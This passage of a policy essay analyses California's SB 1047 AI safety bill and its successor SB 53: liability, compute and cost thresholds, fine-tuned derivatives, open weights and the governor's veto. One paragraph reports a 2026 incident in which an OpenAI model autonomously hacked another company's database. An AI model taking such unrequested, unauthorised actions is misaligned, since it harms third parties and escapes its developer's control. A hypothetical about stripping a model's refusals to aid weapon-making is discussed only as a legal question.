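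The enrolled text matches the second promise. It gave victims of a catastrophe no new claim. Only employees could go to court themselves, and they could seek a temporary order if a developer silenced them or retaliated against them for reporting problems.

The bill might nevertheless have made victims' existing negligence claims easier to win. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute and so caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone the statute was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption. A victim of a biological attack could have tried to invoke it by arguing that the developer breached section 22603, citing the developer's published protocol and audit reports as evidence.

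Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether these provisions created new liability. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) argued on 1 July that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue, and that liability under his bill was "profoundly smaller and more narrow". He added that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred. That was wrong under the 5 June version, which allowed penalties without harm. In its letter three weeks after Wiener's response, Anthropic described the bill as still allowing them.

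Andreessen Horowitz replied that the penalties and shutdown orders were "extraordinary remedies" that went well beyond tort law. It also objected that the bill regulated developers before they had released anything, whereas product liability law applies only once a company sells or distributes a defective product. After the August amendments, a coalition still objected that the bill imposed "untenable liability risks", in a letter dated 23 August and available from the technology trade association CCIA (2024).

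Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill's remedies differed from those in existing negligence law. A company sued for negligence today does not face a penalty based on its computing costs, and the state does not audit its care before anyone is hurt. Wiener's comparison of the bill with existing law was also irrelevant, because section 22608 added the new duties to the old ones. A developer's total liability could only have grown, even if the bill added less than already existed.

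Wiener had a better case on the standard of care. As amended in August, the bill mostly required developers to take the care that negligence law already required, and specified what that care meant for catastrophic risks. A careful developer would have faced new paperwork and some risk of an injunction, but little new risk of paying damages for a disaster. The main change for a careless developer was that the Attorney General could have sued even if no victim did.

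### What survived in SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, in September 2025. It kept the idea of a published safety plan but dropped the general duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its most extensive duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the law does not set a standard for the plan. They must also publish risk assessments for new models and must not make materially false statements about their plans.

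SB 53 did not keep SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own plan, misleads the public or fails to report a serious incident, but the law provides no damages for a disaster, so victims must rely on ordinary negligence law. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and removed a requirement for independent audits. For each violation, the developer of the $200 million model would therefore face at most a twentieth of SB 1047's first penalty. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill had been weakened after technology industry lobbying.

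SB 53 resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal but lacks its central element, shared liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic supported the bill, although it had warned Newsom in August 2024 that transparency requirements alone might let companies publish very weak safety plans and risk only public disapproval.

A 2026 incident exposed another gap. SB 53 did not cover an OpenAI model's hack of another company's database, and Wiener called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The hack was probably excluded because SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have covered autonomous behaviour that nobody had requested, even without an injury, as long as the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 1047, OpenAI might have had to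 report the hack within 72 hours, and it could have faced a penalty if a breach of its duties had caused the damage.

It is uncertain whether the Attorney General had enforced SB 53 or legislators had amended it by late 2026. In November, GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still described the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policies. By early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator had introduced a bill to strengthen the state's safeguards and set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

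## Size thresholds, modified copies and the governor's veto

Almost all of SB 1047's duties fell on the developer of a covered model. The bill used size thresholds to determine who counted as that developer, one for training a model from scratch and another for modifying someone else's. In the veto message, the governor objected to regulating by size and did not discuss liability for misuse.

### Which models were large enough

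The enrolled text covered a model trained from scratch only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer estimated the cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable. No model then available reached the threshold, according to Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024). In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the required computing power.

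The February bill would have covered more models. It had no cost test, and it included any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Critics worried that this would eventually cover much smaller models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. On 5 June Senator Scott Wiener removed the performance test and added the $100 million cost minimum. Some supporters of regulation complained that this weakened the bill.

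From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the operations threshold every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have excluded more and more models. A model trained for $60 million with twice the required operations would not have been covered, however dangerous it was. The committee noted this problem in June and said that fixing it might take new legislation.

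### Who answered for an altered model

As introduced on 7 February, the bill applied its main duties only to covered models that were not "derivative models". A derivative was any copy of another model, modified or not, or a combination of a model with other software. A model remained a derivative however much someone changed it. A company that spent $50 million retraining another firm's model would therefore have had none of the main duties, while the original developer would have had to guard against what the altered model might do.

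Under the California Legislature's 5 June version of the bill, a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* discusses this change under the heading "The Big Fix". Fine-tuners needed to know how much computing power the original had taken to apply this rule, so the bill required developers who made fine-tuning possible to supply the necessary information. However, the text did not say that a model fine-tuned above the 25 percent limit was itself a covered model. Unless the original training counted towards the 10^26 operations threshold for covered models, a heavily altered model might have had no responsible developer.

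The 20 June version replaced the percentage with a fixed number of operations. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became the new model's developer. That threshold was 30 percent of the computing needed to train the smallest covered model, but only 3 percent for a model trained with ten times as much. The same amendments closed a loophole that might have let a developer copy its own model onto different hardware and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative.

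The committee that proposed the new threshold doubted that it was right. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the original training data. The original developer would have been responsible for every alteration between that tiny amount and nearly a third of the original computing, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". Changing a model's behaviour is not the same as giving it a new ability to design weapons, but a small change may be enough to make a model that already has that ability stop refusing requests.

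A description by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) indicates that the July version kept the fixed number and had no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The amendments of 15 August added the $10 million minimum. Calvin described the minimum as permanent because no agency could change it. He added that a person had to do the full amount of fine-tuning themselves to become a developer. This mattered for open models, since many people may each add some training to the same model. Calvin expected existing legal principles to stop people from splitting the work to stay below the threshold.

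The table shows how the enrolled text treated someone who fine-tuned a covered model. The last column follows the literal wording of section 22602(f)(3), the clause on fine-tuned derivatives.

| Fine-tuning compute | Cost | New covered model? | Is the fine-tuner a developer? | Derivative under (f)(3)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3×10^25 operations | Above $10 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above 3×10^25 operations | Below $10 million | No | No | No |
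| Below 3×10^25 operations | Above $10 million | No | No | Yes |
| Below 3×10^25 operations | Below $10 million | No | No | No |

Even in the first row, the original developer kept some responsibility. The California Legislature's enrolled text did not release the developer, whose tests still had to address the creation of other covered models. If the developer neglected that and a catastrophe followed, the Attorney General could have pursued both companies. However, thezvi wrote that a model in that row was the fine-tuner's responsibility "rather than yours", and the Assembly committee had also described responsibility as switching to the fine-tuner.

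### A puzzle about cheap fine-tuning

The fourth row of the table is the most troubling. Suppose someone downloads a covered model, spends $5,000 fine-tuning it to remove its refusals, and uses the result to make a biological weapon. The altered copy does not seem to be a covered model derivative, even though this is one of the most obvious ways to misuse an open model.

Section 22602(f)(3) described a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, the fine-tuning had to stay within the computing limit but cost more than $10 million. The other parts of the definition do not clearly help. They covered unmodified copies, copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", and copies combined with other software. The last might apply if the attacker connected the model to laboratory tools, but not obviously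 if the attacker only asked it questions.

Read literally, the clause covers less fine-tuning as computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million, and the clause covers fine-tuning that costs between $10 million and $30 million. Once prices fall by more than two-thirds, any fine-tune within the limit on operations costs less than $10 million, so the clause covers nothing unless the agency raises that limit. thezvi expected prices to fall that far by January 2027.

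This was probably a drafting mistake. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum to the definition of a new covered model, where it relieved smaller fine-tuners of duties. But similar words in the definition of a derivative removed cheap copies from the original developer's responsibility. Nothing in Calvin's explanation suggests that anyone wanted that result.

A court could have fixed the clause by reading "the cost of which" as describing the limit. A derivative would then have been any fine-tuned copy that stayed below a limit of 3×10^25 operations costing over $10 million. That reading is a little strained, but it makes the two definitions consistent, and section 7 required courts to interpret the bill liberally to achieve its purposes.

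The original developer could probably have been liable even without this fix. A harm counted if the covered model itself had "materially enabled" it, and the attacker's $5,000 copy got nearly all its abilities from the original $100 million of training. The developer's duty to test for the risks of later modifications also applied however little those modifications cost. A developer's lawyers would have replied that if the original model always counted, the legislature had no reason to list derivatives separately. That argument is reasonable, but to accept it a court would have had to believe that legislators meant to exclude the cheapest and easiest kind of tampering.

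Published summaries described the clause in conflicting ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated its wording. The legal blog Inside Global Tech reported that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3×10^25 operations, which reverses the text. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative only as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and thezvi assumed that the original developer remained responsible for cheap fine-tunes. These differences suggest that the problem attracted little notice. The bill never became law, so no court has ruled on the clause, and the interpretation here rests on the text alone.

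### What remained of an open-weight developer's responsibility

The February bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model, including all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person". Because "a person" could mean anyone, a developer that published its weights might have been unable to comply. The 5 June version limited the duty to computers held by the original developer or by a cluster operator, and exempted models released under standard open licences. Later that month the Assembly committee replaced this wording with a simpler rule covering derivatives "controlled by a developer".

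Andreessen Horowitz found a flaw in the new wording. The limit applied to derivatives but not to covered models, so the firm argued that a developer had to be able to shut down a covered model no matter who had it. The flaw was less serious than it looked, because an unmodified copy on someone else's computer already counted as a derivative. The drafting was still careless, and the enrolled version applied the limit to both covered models and derivatives.

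The duty to report safety incidents was similarly limited to incidents that affected the developer's covered model or derivatives it controlled. If criminals misused a downloaded copy, the developer probably had no duty to report it, even if it learned of the crime. The limit makes sense for incidents a developer cannot see, but less sense for those it knows about. Reporting known misuse would have been a small burden, and the state would have learned which published models were being misused.

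thezvi argued that these limits gave open models a "free pass" from an important safety requirement, and that an inability to shut down a dangerous model could be a serious problem for the world. The duty to install safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky releases were different, because they covered derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them. A company could not have escaped responsibility by pointing out that the attacker ran the model on a private computer.

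For an open-weight developer, most of the argument would have been about the decision to publish. Suppose the developer of the model in the $5,000 example had tested only the version that refuses dangerous requests. The Attorney General could have argued that a careful company would also have tested a copy with the refusals removed. If the developer had found in that test that the copy could guide a novice through making a pathogen, publishing the weights would probably have been an unreasonable risk. But if competent testers had found nothing alarming, the developer would have had a good defence.

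Critics feared that the bill would put an end to open models because anyone can fine-tune a model to do harm. thezvi answered that a developer would be liable only if its own lack of reasonable care had caused or materially enabled a harm that the attacker could not otherwise have caused. That is a good answer for most models, though the last condition assumes a strict reading of "materially enabled". For a model that is dangerous once its refusals are removed, reasonable care might have meant not publishing the weights, a consequence thezvi accepted. Andreessen Horowitz emphasised that the public would lose models that outsiders can inspect and that make it easier for new companies to compete.

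### Did the bill cover startups that altered a model?

In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill set no computing-power or cost threshold for derivatives. It concluded that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", including startups that built on open models, would be subject to the law.

That conclusion was wrong even before the August amendments. Since 20 June, the definition of a developer had required initial training or a large amount of fine-tuning, so someone could alter a model and create a derivative without becoming a developer. The missing threshold mostly increased the responsibility of the company that trained the original model.

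The firm was right that the threshold for fine-tuners had no minimum cost, so falling prices could eventually have brought in smaller companies. Its evidence for how soon was poor. It counted three existing models above 3×10^25 operations, but they had used that much in their entire training, and the threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model already covered. It also argued that the $100 million threshold meant little because many AI startups had raised more than that from investors. But that threshold applied to the cost of the computing power used to train one model, which is usually much less than a company's total funding.

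The bill's supporters responded to these concerns with the $10 million minimum. Calvin and the section-by-section summary both stressed that anyone who spent less on fine-tuning had no obligations as a developer. This settled the complaint about startups' direct duties, but businesses could still suddenly lose access to a model if a court ordered its developer to shut it down, an indirect risk the firm had raised.

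### The governor's reasons

In his veto message to the Senate on 29 September, Newsom (2024) wrote that the main question was whether to regulate models by the cost and amount of computing used to develop them or by their actual risks.

Under the bill, a model's size determined whether its developer had to test it, but the ban on release depended on risk. The developer of a huge model with no dangerous abilities would have faced paperwork and audits but could still have released it. Newsom's objection is stronger for models below the threshold, which the bill did not cover, whatever their risks.

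Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. The Assembly committee had similarly written in June that models trained with a tenth of the required computing might one day be able to cause a critical harm. The fixed dollar amounts would have made it hard for the state to respond. But the February bill had partly dealt with smaller models through its performance test, which Wiener dropped in response to industry concerns. Newsom's point was a better reason to extend the bill to some smaller models than to leave the largest ones without its safety rules.

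Newsom also feared that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". That could happen, but he gave no evidence for it in his veto message, and the bill did not declare smaller models safe.

He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a model made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk environment, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it". Judging risk by setting makes sense for a hospital that uses AI to choose treatments, but it works badly for deliberate misuse, because the attacker chooses the setting. A model that a company offers for writing emails can also help someone attack a power station, and a developer that publishes a model's weights may never learn where people use them. He also overstated the burden on basic functions, since the bill's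 duties applied to the model as a whole and did not require a separate assessment of every use.

Newsom wanted regulation that could adapt and that rested on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to work by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was preparing guidance on national security risks, and to his own administration's studies of threats to infrastructure. The bill already had some of this flexibility. It required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and the state agency's guidance had to be consistent with it. When updating the thresholds, the agency also had to consider the computing power used to train models identified as dangerous. However, the agency could not lower the dollar amounts, a limitation that Newsom did not specifically mention.

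Newsom objected to the bill's design, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the view that the state had no role in national security risks from AI, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

In his veto message, Newsom did not discuss causation, the standard of reasonable care, developers' liability for misuse by others, modified copies or open weights, so the message does not show whether he thought the bill had divided responsibility fairly. He came closest when he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but he did not say who the bad actors were. The phrase usually suggests criminals, whom existing laws already punish. He may also have meant developers that neglect safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", since he had just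 called for both.

In a public statement the same day, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. He said that companies building extremely powerful technology still faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that the industry's voluntary promises were not enforceable. He rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, saying that leading AI experts had helped write it, and complained that Newsom had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough.

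Those two criticisms can both be true, because a bill can cover too few models and still demand too much of the ones it covers. Wiener's stronger point was that the veto left no replacement for the bill's rules on the largest models, although Newsom had written that developers must adopt safety protocols. But victims could still sue developers for negligence.
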